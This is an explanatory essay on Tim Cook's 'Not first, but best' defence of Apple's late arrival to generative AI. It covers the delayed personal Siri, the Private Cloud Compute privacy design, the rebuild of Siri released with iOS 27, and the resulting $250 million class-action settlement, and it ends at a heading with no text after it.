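# Tim Cook's defence of Apple's late arrival to AI

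## What Tim Cook said, and when

Tim Cook was chief executive of Apple from August 2011 until 31 August 2026. During his last three years in the post, critics said Apple had come late to generative artificial intelligence, the kind of AI that writes text and makes pictures on request. Cook's best-known answer was "Not first, but best." He gave it to Ben Cohen of the *Wall Street Journal* in an interview in the summer of 2024 at Caffè Macs, the canteen on Apple's campus in California. Cohen's article ran in the newspaper's magazine on 20 October 2024. *Tim Cook defends Apple coming late to AI with four words* (Lovejoy, 2024) reported the defence on the Apple news site 9to5Mac the next day.

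Cook was repeating an established Apple phrase. In the passage that 9to5Mac reprinted, Cohen recalled hearing it "over and over" from Cook and other Apple executives, and presented it as the closest thing Apple has to a theory of itself. Siegler was unimpressed, writing in *Apple Claps Back* that anyone who had followed Apple for long already knew the idea, and that Apple was plainly trying to use it to frame the story. That seems right. The phrase's familiarity doesn't weaken Cook's argument, but it does mean he was applying an existing company principle to AI, which raises the question of whether it fits.

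The rule is narrower than the slogan because it applies only when Apple can't be both first and best. Thurrott's *Tim Cook* gives more of Cook's answer than 9to5Mac did. Cook said Apple was "perfectly fine with not being first", since a really good product takes many rounds of revision and worry over every detail, and sometimes that takes longer. Being both first and best would be "fantastic", but if Apple could manage only one, he said, a hundred out of a hundred people at the company would pick being best. Cook thus accepted his critics' point that others had got there earlier, but denied that it mattered much. His defence therefore depends on whether Apple's product was the best, which hardly anyone outside Apple could judge in October 2024, apart from people running test versions, because Apple had not yet released it.

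The product was Apple Intelligence, Apple's brand for the generative AI features it had announced that June. Cook told Cohen that it would make the experience of using Apple's devices "profoundly different", and compared it to the iPod's click wheel, the ring used to scroll through songs, and the iPhone's touch interface, which replaced a phone's keys. He was predicting that AI would change how people operate their phones, which is a bigger promise than a set of useful extras. As evidence, he said he had started reading summaries instead of long emails: "It's changed my life." Thurrott called the feature bland, which is harsh but not unfair, since other companies' chatbots could already summarise an email.

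Apple launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024 with Apple Intelligence as the main attraction, but the phones reached buyers without it. Cook expected that in the long run this would not be "even a footnote". In a section of the article translated in prog.world's *Apple Intelligence could be on par with the iPod's scroll wheel*, Cohen wrote that on the morning the phones went on sale, Apple's AI met neither half of the company's motto.

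### What Apple was late with

Apple already had AI in Siri, its voice assistant, which has been on the iPhone since 2011. Siri sets timers, sends messages and answers spoken questions. But Apple lacked a product built on a foundation model, a large AI model that developers train on a broad range of data and then adapt to many tasks. The older Siri matched each request to one of a limited set of commands, while a foundation model can draft a letter, summarise a contract or carry on a conversation without anyone programming each task separately.

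The public saw the difference when OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Quartz reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta then released chatbots, AI chips and AI software features, while Apple kept quiet until it unveiled Apple Intelligence in June 2024. The package could proofread text and change its tone, create images, and make new emoji from a typed description. Apple also promised a more natural and personal Siri, and access to ChatGPT directly from the device. Among existing phones, only the iPhone 15 Pro models could run it.

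How late Apple was depends on which date one counts to. The announcement came about a year and a half after ChatGPT, and the first features reached users in late October 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT. The rebuilt assistant, which Apple calls Siri AI, came out with the iPhone software iOS 27 in September 2026, close to four years after ChatGPT. Cook said his four words when the gap still looked like two years at most. Even then, Lovejoy noted, a report from the day before suggested that many people inside Apple agreed with the critics.

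### How the defence changed

By October 2024, Cook had been responding for more than a year to criticism that Apple was late to AI. On 3 August 2023 he took part in Apple's quarterly earnings call, where managers present results to financial analysts and take questions. Near the end, Sidney Ho of Deutsche Bank remarked that Apple, unlike many of its peers, did not talk much about AI. *Tim Cook answers critics* (Hetzner, 2023) cites a count by the news site MarketWatch, which found six mentions of AI on Apple's call, all in that exchange, compared with 73 on Microsoft's and 90 on that of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

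Cook replied that AI and machine learning were "integral to virtually every product" Apple built, and gave the example of the Apple Watch detecting when its wearer has fallen. This was true but didn't quite address the question, because investors were asking about foundation models, which fall detection doesn't require. Cook also said that Apple tended to "announce things as they come to market" and that he meant to continue doing so. This was a real policy, but Apple dropped it within a year. In June 2024 it announced a set of AI features months before their release, including Siri functions that it later postponed.

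In the 2023 answer, Cook argued that Apple had been doing AI all along and simply did not advertise it. He did not admit that Apple was behind. By saying "Not first, but best", he concedes that Apple was late but can treat the delay as a choice.

On Apple's earnings call of 31 July 2025, Cook called AI "one of the most profound technologies of our lifetime" (Outlook Business, *Tim Cook Tells Apple Staff, AI is 'Ours to Grab'*). He also said that Apple was "significantly growing" its investments in AI and was "very open" to buying other companies if that would speed up its plans (PYMNTS, *Apple to 'Significantly' Invest in AI, Warns of $1 Billion Tariff Hit*). The more personal Siri was now due in 2026.

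The next day, 1 August, Cook spoke to the whole staff. Bloomberg obtained an account from its sources, which MacRumors' *Tim Cook Defends Apple's AI Delay* summarises. Cook told employees that AI would be bigger than smartphones or the internet. "Apple must do this. Apple will do this," he said, calling the opportunity "sort of ours to grab". He also repeated his old argument, saying "We've rarely been first" and citing the Mac, iPhone, iPad and iPod as precedents.

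These two lines of thought conflict. If Apple can safely arrive late because it usually has, it has no particular need to hurry and can sensibly keep revising until the product is good. But "must" implies that Apple has something to lose. So does its readiness to buy other firms, because a company comfortable with its timing has little reason to make acquisitions to move faster.

Some of the difference comes from the audience. In 2024 Cook was talking to a magazine writer for what Siegler called a "puffy piece". In August 2025 he was talking to employees while Meta was luring away Apple's AI engineers with very large pay packages and morale was falling. MacRumors suspects he wanted to reassure them. A pep talk is poor evidence of strategy, but the promise of more money, which Cook made while speaking to investors on the earnings call, is consistent with what he told employees.

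### The last earnings call and the handover

Early in 2026, Cook first spoke publicly about Apple's arrangement to use Gemini, Google's family of foundation models, for the new Siri. Cult of Mac's *Apple CEO commits to ‘personal and private’ AI for users* reports that he was "very happy with the collaboration with Google" and said Apple would continue developing its own models. At the end of January, Oreskovic (2026), in *Apple’s blowout Q1 results*, reported holiday sales billions of dollars above expectations and, in the same headline, described the company as "floundering in AI". Apple showed Siri AI at its developers' conference on 8 June, but the Associated Press report in Scripps News' *Apple unveils an upgraded Siri voice assistant with new AI features* (2026) still described a company trying to catch up with its rivals.

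Cook held his ninetieth and last earnings call on 30 July 2026. The complete transcript, published in *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026), does not contain the four words. Analysts asked what Siri AI would cost to run, whether it would sell iPhones over the holidays, and what was preventing a launch in Europe and China, but none asked whether Apple was late. Cook had no complete plan to offer on the cost, though he said that Apple was already spending "quite a bit more" on AI.

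Cook was enthusiastic about the product itself. He called private AI that draws on personal context (the user's own messages, mail, calendar and files) "a very big idea". Some requests run on the device, an ability he called "sort of a competitive weapon". Others go to servers, including Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for requests too demanding for the device. Apple designed this system so that it cannot keep or read the data.

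Cook also said Apple "began laying the groundwork" for AI in 2017, when it introduced the Neural Engine, a part of its chips that handles the calculations AI models need. He had given the same answer in August 2023, but without the date. If Apple's work on AI is counted from 2017, it began five years before ChatGPT, and the charge of lateness mostly fails. The chips do matter, since Apple wants as much as possible to run on the phone itself. But nobody had accused Apple of being late with chips, and a chip that can run AI models is not an assistant.

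After an interview with Cook about the same results, Fox Business pointed out in *Apple posts record June quarter as iPhone sales surge* that Apple needed Google's Gemini for the assistant. Cook also told Fox that he had "nothing negative" to say about open-source models, which anyone may download and use. Fox Business took this as a sign that Apple would be pragmatic about whose models it puts in its products. On the evening of the call, Oreskovic (2026) still stated as fact in *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* that Apple had been "late to the AI game" and had struggled to develop its own models.

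In August 2026, Cook's last month in the post, his published interviews and statements dealt with his legacy and with manufacturing. Miller's *Tim Cook on his Apple legacy* reports a CBS conversation about his legacy, and Silicon Valley Daily's *Apple Opens Advanced Manufacturing Center in Houston* (2026) includes his statement on manufacturing.

In a memo to employees on 31 August 2026, his last day as chief executive, Cook praised his successor's grasp of what it takes to build products (Miller, 2026, *Read Tim Cook’s full memo to Apple employees on his last day*). John Ternus, who had run Apple's hardware engineering, became chief executive on 1 September, and Cook became executive chairman, still in charge of Apple's dealings with Washington and Beijing (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). In his first longer interview after the change, Cook spoke to the *Independent* about his new role and his support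 for young artists in London (Nicolas, 2026, *Tim Cook im Interview*).

Ternus is now responsible for the timing of Apple's AI. Bloomberg called AI "Job No. 1" in its headline on the handover, which Parekh quotes. Chawake (2026) wrote in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* that by November Ternus was reportedly pressing Apple's engineers to speed up their AI plans. The aim is to turn Siri into an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as booking or buying, with little supervision. Apple could deliver it as early as 2027.

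## Cook's case for arriving late

Cook's remarks and those of his defenders outside Apple together form an argument for arriving late, though he never set it out step by step.

1. Customers choose the better product, even if another company sold one earlier.
2. A really good product takes many rounds of revision, and therefore time.
3. A late entrant can see what others got wrong and avoid it.
4. Apple owns the devices, the chips, the operating system and the distribution, so it can turn a general technology into a feature that people use.
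5. Apple therefore loses little by arriving late with AI, as long as what it brings is better.

In an answer that Thurrott quotes, Cook said Apple would rather take extra time for revision than go "running to get something out first".

Cook was less direct about customers. His claim that everyone at Apple would choose being best is about staff preferences, and buyers may settle for something that is good enough and already on sale. He came closer to addressing buyers in his August 2025 talk to employees. After listing Apple's earlier late entries, he said that Apple had invented the "modern" versions of those products, and added "This is how I feel about AI", according to The Star's *Apple CEO tells staff AI is ‘ours to grab’* (2025). That comparison helps his case only if buyers preferred the later, better product.

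On the earnings call of 2 May 2024, before Apple had unveiled Apple Intelligence, Cook said that Apple's integration of hardware, software and services, its own chips, and its focus on privacy would set it apart in AI (Six Colors, 2024). Six Colors found it interesting that he singled out generative AI, since Apple had not spent the previous few years building that into its products. Apple already had all of the advantages he listed before ChatGPT was released, and he did not include skill in making foundation models.

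The idea that Apple learns from others' mistakes comes mostly from defenders, and even they only hint at it. The closest version is in *Don't count out Apple in the 'AI race'*, a *Fortune* commentary by Brotman and Sack (2025), the two founders of the firm Forum3. They argue that Apple has historically combined existing technologies, such as MP3 files and satellite positioning, with interfaces that people find easy to use. Building on other companies' inventions is not quite the same as learning from their mistakes. Brotman and Sack also make the boldest version of the ownership claim, writing that Apple "doesn't need to compete on model performance" and only has to integrate AI well.

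Brotman and Sack think Apple can win despite being late, but they called themselves frustrated iPhone users and thought the delays suggested that Apple's AI leaders lacked urgency or vision. Cook makes a stronger claim, that the extra time is part of what makes the product good.

### What owning the phone is worth

A chatbot app on an iPhone can use what its user types and whatever the user lets it connect to. The operating system otherwise keeps each app's data separate. Apple writes the operating system, so it can give its own assistant access to more of that data.

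At the June 2026 launch, Fortune (2026) described Siri AI as able to draw on real-time information and personal device data. Suppose a woman asks when she should leave work to meet her mother at the airport. The answer depends on traffic, the flight number in a text message and the last meeting in her calendar. She might have to find the flight number and meeting time herself and paste them into an ordinary chatbot, but an assistant that can read her personal data can look them up for her.

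The operating system can also let an assistant act inside other apps. Brotman and Sack imagine telling Siri to repeat a usual Starbucks order, restock the pantry through the grocery service Instacart or post to LinkedIn, without opening an app. The user has already logged in to those services on the phone, which removes a tedious obstacle for an agent. But Apple doesn't own Starbucks or LinkedIn, so this part of the advantage also depends on other companies' cooperation.

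When Apple's chips can handle a request on the phone, the request uses no server time and its data stays on the device.

Apple also has an advantage in distribution. A new AI company has to persuade people one by one to install its app or buy its device, while Apple can add an assistant to phones people already own through a software update. Apple's latest figure is more than 2.5 billion active devices, which Ternus confirmed on the earnings call of 2 November 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion active devices gives Apple Services a massive audience* (2026). Apple (2026) first announced passing that mark in January.

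The Siri AI update reaches many people quickly, but far fewer than 2.5 billion. That figure counts devices of every kind, including many that belong to the same person, and older phones lack the power to run the new assistant. When an analyst asked in January what share of users had a capable phone, Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, would say only that it was "growing", Fortune (2026) reported. In November Parekh was still talking about rolling out Siri AI "to more customers", in remarks quoted in Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026).

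Selling the device also gives Apple another way to pay for AI. Cook said in December 2024 that Apple had never considered charging for Apple Intelligence, which he saw as a basic feature like the multitouch screen (MacRumors summarised the interview in *Apple CEO Tim Cook Opens Up About AI Plans*). Parekh explained in November 2026 that Apple now treats Siri AI as part of what the customer buys with the device, so it sets aside some of the sale price and counts it as revenue over the device's life. A company that sells only a chatbot has no phone sale to draw on. However, Six Colors notes that subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plan, may get more daily use of the AI features that run on servers.

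### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Privacy is the item on Cook's list where Apple has the most technical work to show. In iMessage, Apple can use end-to-end encryption, where only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. That doesn't work for a large model running on Apple's servers, because the server needs the unencrypted request to produce an answer. Cloud AI providers have therefore usually asked customers to trust their promise not to keep the data. Outsiders generally can't check such a promise, according to *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical overview that Apple's engineers published in June 2024.

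Apple makes the user's device check the server before sending it any data, such as a long exchange of family messages and several calendars for a request to plan a holiday.

The phone first checks whether the task is too demanding for its on-device model. If so, it builds a request containing the prompt, the personal data needed for the task, and the choice of model and settings.

Next, the phone needs a server. A load balancer, which spreads work across machines, offers a small group of servers that are probably free. It has no information about who is making the request. To prove that it is entitled to use the service, the phone sends a single-use token based on a blind signature, a technique that lets Apple approve a token without being able to link it to a particular user later. The traffic also passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from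 Apple.

The phone then checks the servers. Each one must present a certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware, and a cryptographic measurement of the software it is running, which changes if anyone alters the code. The phone compares the measurement with a public log of released software and sends nothing if there is no match. If there is a match, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked, and not the relay or the load balancer, have the keys to open it.

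The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the plan and deletes the data. Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to inspect a running machine, such as remote command lines and general-purpose logs. Only a fixed set of reviewed measurements can leave the server. The server's storage also gets new random encryption keys at each restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable. Apple says that even employees with administrative access can't see what users send.

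Outside researchers can check much of this. Apple commits to recording every version of the server software in a public log, from which it can't remove entries unnoticed, and to publishing the software within 90 days. It also promised to let researchers run a copy on a Mac and to reward them for finding serious flaws. If Apple installed a version that secretly kept user data, users' phones wouldn't send data to it unless Apple had first put that version's fingerprint in the log.

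Apple originally ran the whole system on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding work, including complex reasoning and the use of tools by agents, would run in Google's data centres on Nvidia and Intel processors. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices accept only versions it has approved. For the most sensitive components, proof of what a server is running must rest on hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so that one compromised supplier is not enough to fake the proof. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over that summer's preview period. The move weakens the ownership argument a little, since the hardest requests now run on machines Apple neither designed nor houses.

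### What the system does not protect against

The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the original design within days of the announcement. Its review, *PCC* (2024), called the design exceptional and said it went beyond most other cloud AI services. The reviewers had only Apple's description, because the code was not yet out, and they wrote two years before the move into Google's data centres. But most of the limits they identified come from the basic design and so probably still apply.

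Most importantly, the server works on readable data. Homomorphic encryption would let a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, but Trail of Bits considered it still too slow for large models at this scale. While the server works on the holiday plan, the family's messages sit in its memory in a form that a successful attacker could read. Apple acknowledges this risk, and its own account of the threats includes an attacker with physical access who extracts data during processing. Its defence is to make such an attack expensive and to prevent the attacker from choosing a victim. Each request can go to only a few servers, and nobody can steer a particular person's requests towards a compromised one.

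Users still have to trust Apple. Trail of Bits points out that Apple effectively owns the keys used to authenticate the servers. Apple also writes the phone software that checks them. The public log makes cheating much easier to discover, but Apple can take up to 90 days to publish the software behind a fingerprint, so cheating might be discovered only after it has done harm.

Hardware can also leak data. Earlier in 2024, Trail of Bits had disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics processors that let one program read another user's AI output on the same machine. Apple's M2 chip was still vulnerable when the review appeared, although the reviewers thought the difficulty of reaching a chosen victim's server would reduce the risk.

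The anonymity hides who sends a request but not what it contains. If the messages include the family's names and address, the model receives them. Trail of Bits considered this a modest risk if Apple uses the servers only to answer requests, the only use Apple describes. Training models on the requests would be much worse, because a model can retain parts of its training data.

Apple's privacy system doesn't make an assistant's answers correct, and it can't undo a mistake by an assistant that has permission to read someone's mail and act on it. Ordinary cloud services have the same weaknesses and usually fewer defences, so this is no reason to prefer them. Apple has a good claim to be best on privacy, but Cook promised the best product, and privacy alone doesn't make an assistant good.

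### Does waiting make the product better?

The main weakness in Cook's logic is that time improves a product only if the company uses that time well. "Iteration" means trying something, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. OpenAI and Google were already doing this with chatbots that the public used every day while Apple was preparing its first generative features. If quality comes from many rounds of revision, the advantage should go to the company that has completed the most, and a company that starts early has more time for them.

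This matters particularly for foundation models, because much of the skill in training them comes from practice. Engineers find out which data and methods work by building one model after another, and many of their failures never become public, which limits how much a late entrant can learn from others' mistakes. Apple's designers could buy a rival's music player and see what was wrong with it, but they can't learn from using a rival's chatbot which training runs failed or why. In October 2024 Apple's internal estimates put it about two years behind in AI, according to iClarified's *Tim Cook on AI*.

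Apple's privacy design may even slow the company's learning. Trail of Bits warned that, with so little logging, Apple's engineers might not notice when people's real requests start to differ from the model's training data. Apple can still test with volunteers and invented examples, but it gives up some of the feedback it would get from keeping users' conversations. I think the privacy is worth that loss for many users.

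Defenders reply that Apple doesn't need this skill because it can buy the model. Brotman and Sack pointed to Apple's $130 billion in cash and suggested that it could hire the people it lacked or acquire a company such as Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Apple eventually turned to Google's technology. Few people mind who made the parts of a phone that works well, so the reply is good as long as Apple can still buy strong models on reasonable terms.

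Cook's case for arriving late depends partly on how the AI market develops, which Apple doesn't control. According to Axios' *Tim Cook's legacy hinges on Apple's AI bet*, Cook "could look like a genius" for avoiding the sums that others spent on models if these become a commodity, something many suppliers offer at similar quality and price. But if OpenAI, Anthropic or another AI company builds a successful device of its own, people may ask why Apple didn't use its money to secure a stronger position.

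If another company did much of the work on the model Apple is buying, Apple can no longer justify its delay by the time it takes to perfect a model. It can still point to the work of fitting the model into the phone, which is where its first attempt at the new Siri failed. Craig Federighi, its head of software, told employees in August 2025 that Apple had tried to merge Siri's old command system with one based on large language models, the kind of foundation model behind chatbots. According to the account in The Star, he said this approach "wasn't going to get us to Apple quality". Apple therefore rebuilt Siri on a single new design, which he said would allow a much bigger upgrade than it had planned.

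Cook's supporters can fairly say that Apple followed his rule by holding back a product that wasn't good enough. But buying a model would not have solved this problem by itself, because the difficulty was integration, which Brotman and Sack say Apple does best.

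## The critics' case that Apple missed its own deadline

Apple had been advertising the new Siri for several months when it delayed the release in March 2025. This gives critics a better complaint than the one Cook answered in 2024. A company can release a product late without letting anybody down if it keeps quiet until the product is ready, but Apple described a more personal Siri in June 2024, used it to sell the iPhone 16 that autumn, and didn't release it until September 2026. When Cook told staff in August 2025 that Apple had rarely been first, the top-rated reader comment under MacRumors' report was that being first wasn't the issue, and that Apple had made a promise and gone back on it.

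### The promise of June 2024

Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence on 10 June 2024, at its annual developer conference. Some of the Siri improvements in the press release were modest. Siri would understand people who stumbled over their words, keep track of a conversation and accept typed requests. Apple delivered these, as Ulanoff (2025) confirms in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*.

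The other improvements required Siri to use personal information about its owner. Apple's examples included asking when Mom's flight would land, and asking for a podcast a friend had recommended without remembering whether the recommendation came by text or email. Siri would also process what was on the screen, so that it could add an address from a message to the sender's contact card, and it would carry out hundreds of actions inside apps, such as sending someone Saturday's barbecue photos. Apple later failed to deliver these features, known as personal context, onscreen awareness and app actions, on time.

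Apple was careless about tenses. The main text of the release mostly put these features in the future, but Apple wrote in one picture caption that "Siri can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps". Near the end, Apple added that "some features" would come over the next year, without saying which. A close reader could tell that something would arrive later, but not that it would be the personal Siri.

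Apple's public deadline was vague and presumably ran out in June 2025. The company also had a more exact private deadline, since Craig Federighi told Ulanoff that it had expected to finish by December 2024 or, failing that, by spring 2025.

Apple released the features on 14 September 2026, just over 27 months after announcing them. Critics can fairly use that figure for how long the public waited, but it overstates how far Apple missed its target, since Apple never said that everything would come at once. The features were about 21 months late by Apple's internal target of December 2024, and about 15 months late by the end of the release window it gave publicly.

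### From the iPhone 16 to iOS 27

The September 2024 advertising is harder to defend than the June announcement, because by then people could buy the phone. MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026) lists product presentations, Apple's website and a television commercial with the actor Bella Ramsey among the places where Apple promoted the personal Siri. Apple then released Apple Intelligence in stages in late October, December, January and April, according to Thurrott's *Tim Cook, Apple, and AI* (2025), but none of those updates contained the personal Siri.

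MacTech (2026) dates the postponement to 7 March 2025. MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri* (2026) reports that Apple also withdrew its Siri advertisements, but millions of people had bought the phones by then.

At the next developers' conference, on 9 June 2025, Federighi addressed the Siri delay near the start. "This work needed more time to reach our high-quality bar," he said, according to Liedtke's (2025) Associated Press report, *Apple admits it's not ready to roll out Siri AI*. Apple spent most of the event on a new look for its software and on smaller AI tools. Dipanjan Chatterjee, an analyst at Forrester Research, called the silence around Siri "deafening". Francisco Jeronimo of IDC was kinder, and thought Apple was showing that it still had a plan for AI, even if it would take longer. Apple soon confirmed that the new Siri would come in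 2026.

Apple's Siri features slipped again after that. *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026), by the blogger Michael Tsai, lists an earlier post of his from 13 February 2026 titled "Gemini-Powered Siri Features Delayed". Apple had agreed to use Google's AI only the month before.

On 8 June 2026 Apple finally unveiled Siri AI, which it described in *WWDC26* (2026) as "an entirely new version of Siri". Nolan (2026), in *Apple debuts Siri AI at WWDC*, noted that it delivered improvements Apple had first promised in 2024. The official iOS 27 release notes, reprinted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*, support this. They list personal context, app actions and onscreen awareness, the features missing since 2024.

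Some customers had to wait longer. Siri AI launched as a beta, or unfinished version, and at first only in English, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026). Apple added more languages on 26 October. In the European Union, Siri AI did not come to iPhones and iPads with iOS 27, though Apple planned to offer it there on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that obliges the largest technology platforms to open up to competitors. Apple says that regulators accepted none of its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. If so, the European delay is the result of a legal dispute and is little evidence of a problem with Apple's engineering, but customers there who bought an iPhone 16 for its Siri still have to wait.

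### Why the first version failed

Federighi explained the delay just after the June 2025 conference, in a joint interview with Ulanoff and with Mark Spoonauer of Tom's Guide. Apple had been working on two designs for Siri's underlying software. *Apple WWDC Interview* (Spoonauer, 2025) reports that the first, V1, was working shortly before the 2024 conference and that Apple built the demonstrations on it. The second, V2, was a deeper design that Apple already knew it would eventually want.

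The personal features depend on several parts working together. A semantic index on the device lets software search a person's messages and mail by meaning as well as by exact words. "App intents" are actions that developers make available to the operating system. A language model has to interpret the user's request, search the index, and choose the right actions in the right order. To answer the question about Mom's flight, Siri must identify Mom, find the right message among thousands, read the flight number, look up the flight and report the arrival time.

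A mistake at any of these steps spoils the answer. For illustration, if each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole request succeeds only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). That is good enough for a filmed demonstration, but not for an assistant that tells people when to leave for the airport.

Apple spent months extending V1 to more apps and improving its search. Federighi said that V1's limitations still kept it below the standard customers expected, and that more time would not have changed this. In spring 2025 Apple realised it had to move to V2, and by his account it told the public as soon as it knew.

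He didn't tell the two journalists what the limitations were. The most likely clue is that he told staff that August that Apple had tried to merge Siri's old command system with a language model. An assistant with two systems first has to decide which should handle a request, and some requests need both. "Wake me an hour before Mom lands" combines an alarm, which the old Siri could set, with a search through personal messages, which it couldn't do. V2's single design avoids passing requests between two systems.

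Some critics suspected that Apple had faked the 2024 demonstration. MacRumors (2025) reports that Federighi told the *Wall Street Journal* that Apple had filmed "real working software", and that Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, rejected the word "demoware". Bloomberg had described the technology as a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it in autumn 2024, according to Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*. Both accounts can be true, since a prototype that answers questions its makers have prepared is real software but still far from a product. This clears Apple of faking the demonstration but does not justify the commercials, because viewers assume that the phone in the shop can do what the advertisement shows.

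### Why the rebuild took until 2026

Mike Rockwell, the Apple vice president who took over Siri in 2025, explained the delay to journalists in June 2026. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* prints his explanation in full. He said that in 2025 Apple had a first version working that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri". It added tool calling, which lets a language model hand parts of a job to other software. Apple felt this version fell short of what it wanted to offer, so it chose another design it had, which required far more extensive changes. The team "tore it to the ground", in his words, and rebuilt Siri on new models.

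Siri AI is a bigger product than the one Apple promised in 2024. It has its own app, works with images as well as words, and behaves the same way on everything from the Mac to the AirPods, so Apple spent some of the extra time expanding it. But someone who bought an iPhone 16 to ask Siri about flights might well have preferred the smaller upgrade a year earlier, if it worked.

Rockwell's account is hard to reconcile with Federighi's. In June 2025 Ulanoff asked whether V2 meant rebuilding Siri completely, and Federighi said it did not. He said that V1 was "sort of half" of V2 and that Apple already had V2 running internally. A year later Rockwell described tearing down the old Siri. Perhaps Apple kept the index and the app actions and replaced the assistant that used them, in which case both men could be right. Or Apple may have gone further after the summer of 2025 than Federighi expected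 at the time.

Rockwell gives a better explanation of why Apple chose to rebuild than of why the work took so long. If V2 was running in June 2025, Apple still needed another 15 months to release it. The models probably account for part of that time, since a new design would not have helped much without a model good enough to run it. Apple used Google's Gemini in training the models behind Siri AI, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), and it reached its agreement with Google only in January 2026. Axios wrote that Apple "was forced to rely on models from Google" to get even this far.

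TechRadar's *'We tore it to the ground'* (2026) objects that a company with Apple's talent and experience should arguably have known from the start what a true AI assistant would need, especially with so many rival models to study. This objection relies partly on hindsight. Apple's rivals could build a chatbot from nothing, while Apple had an assistant that people already relied on for alarms and messages, so adding to it was a reasonable first idea. But Federighi said that Apple knew even in 2024 that it would eventually want V2, so it announced features built on a design it already planned to replace. TechRadar still thought that Apple was probably right to abandon the first version.

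### Doubts and departures inside Apple

On 20 October 2024, the day the *Wall Street Journal* published Cook's four-word defence, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that some people at Apple thought its generative AI was more than two years behind the leaders. Apple then took almost 23 more months to release the new Siri, so the pessimists were closer to the truth than the managers who were counting on December. Gurman's report shows that some people at Apple had serious doubts while the commercials were on air, but it doesn't prove that those managers knew they would miss the date.

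The postponement led Apple to move Siri from John Giannandrea, its head of AI, to Rockwell, a change Tsai had recorded by 21 March 2025, two weeks after Apple announced the delay. This matters when judging Rockwell's explanation, because a manager who inherits a troubled project has little reason to speak well of what was there before.

The departures to Meta came to light in the summer of 2025, after Apple had already given up on V1, so they can't explain why it failed. They may have slowed the rebuild, though MacRumors mentions only "several" engineers. In the same report, MacRumors wrote that Apple had discussed using technology from OpenAI or Anthropic for Siri, and had talked to the AI companies Perplexity and Mistral about possibly acquiring them. Meta's money was surely the main attraction, but an engineer building Apple's models might also have wondered how long Apple would need its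 own models.

### The lawsuits and the settlement

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in a federal court in California on 19 March 2025, twelve days after the postponement. Seven related cases followed, and the lawyers combined them into a complaint of more than 200 pages on behalf of 69 named buyers. The buyers argued they had paid too much for phones that lacked the promised Siri. According to CTV News, they accused Apple of promoting AI abilities that "did not exist at the time".

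The plaintiffs' lawyers set out the case in Clarkson, Hart, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action*. Two pieces of evidence in the filing are more useful than the general accusations. A Morgan Stanley survey found that the upgraded Siri was the Apple Intelligence feature that most interested prospective iPhone buyers. And the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertising, concluded that Apple gave the impression the new Siri was available at launch. Apple had described Apple Intelligence as "available now"; Thurrott reports that it later removed those words from its website.

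Apple asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2025. It argued that the buyers had not properly shown that they relied on its claims about Siri, that it had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features, and that it had said from the start that features would arrive over time. The June 2024 press release partly supports the last point. The number of features is less persuasive if the Morgan Stanley survey is right, because buyers who wanted the new Siri would gain little from other features, such as the emoji maker.

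The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement in principle in December 2025, and the lawyers filed a $250 million settlement in May 2026. Apple admitted no wrongdoing. It said it had settled claims about "the availability of two additional features", in a statement that Lake (2026) quotes in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has ruled only on the settlement's terms, in its *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). So critics can't cite the case as proof that Apple deceived anyone, though they can cite the advertising body's finding.

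The $250 million settlement is about one day's profit for Apple, which earned $23.4 billion in the quarter that ended in June 2025, according to Thurrott. It covers every iPhone 16 model and both iPhone 15 Pro models, if a US resident bought the phone in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. That is roughly 37 million phones, so the fund comes to less than $7 each. The buyers' experts estimated that people had overpaid by $61.06 per phone, which would make about $2.3 billion in total, nine times the size of the fund.

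Individual payments will be higher because most people don't file claims. The standard amount is $25 per phone, but it can rise to $95 or fall below $25 depending on how many people apply. Lake cites a calculation by the newsletter TidBITS that about 7 million claims would bring the payment down to $25, while 1.8 million or fewer would allow the maximum. In November 2026 the buyers' lawyers told the court that claimants would probably receive at least the full $61.06. The lawyers may ask for up to $70 million of the fund.

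The court gave preliminary approval on 17 July 2026. It rejected an objection from five of the buyers, who thought the deal combined claims of very different value. People have until 21 December 2026 to apply. PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected* reports that the judge will hold the final hearing on 24 February 2027, seven months earlier than first planned. Apple's customers will get no money before then.

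Tsai thought $25 was little consolation for someone who had spent more than $800 on a phone because of features that never came. But he couldn't think of a sensible remedy. Letting people return the phone a year later wouldn't help much, since most no longer had their previous one.

Shareholders have also sued Apple. MacTech reports that Eric Tucker filed a proposed class action in June 2025, alleging that Apple made false statements about Siri that hurt its share price. The consumer settlement does not cover the shareholders' claims, and it expressly excludes a securities case led by a Florida police pension fund and a second case in which shareholders sue on Apple's behalf.

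### Did Apple follow Cook's rule?

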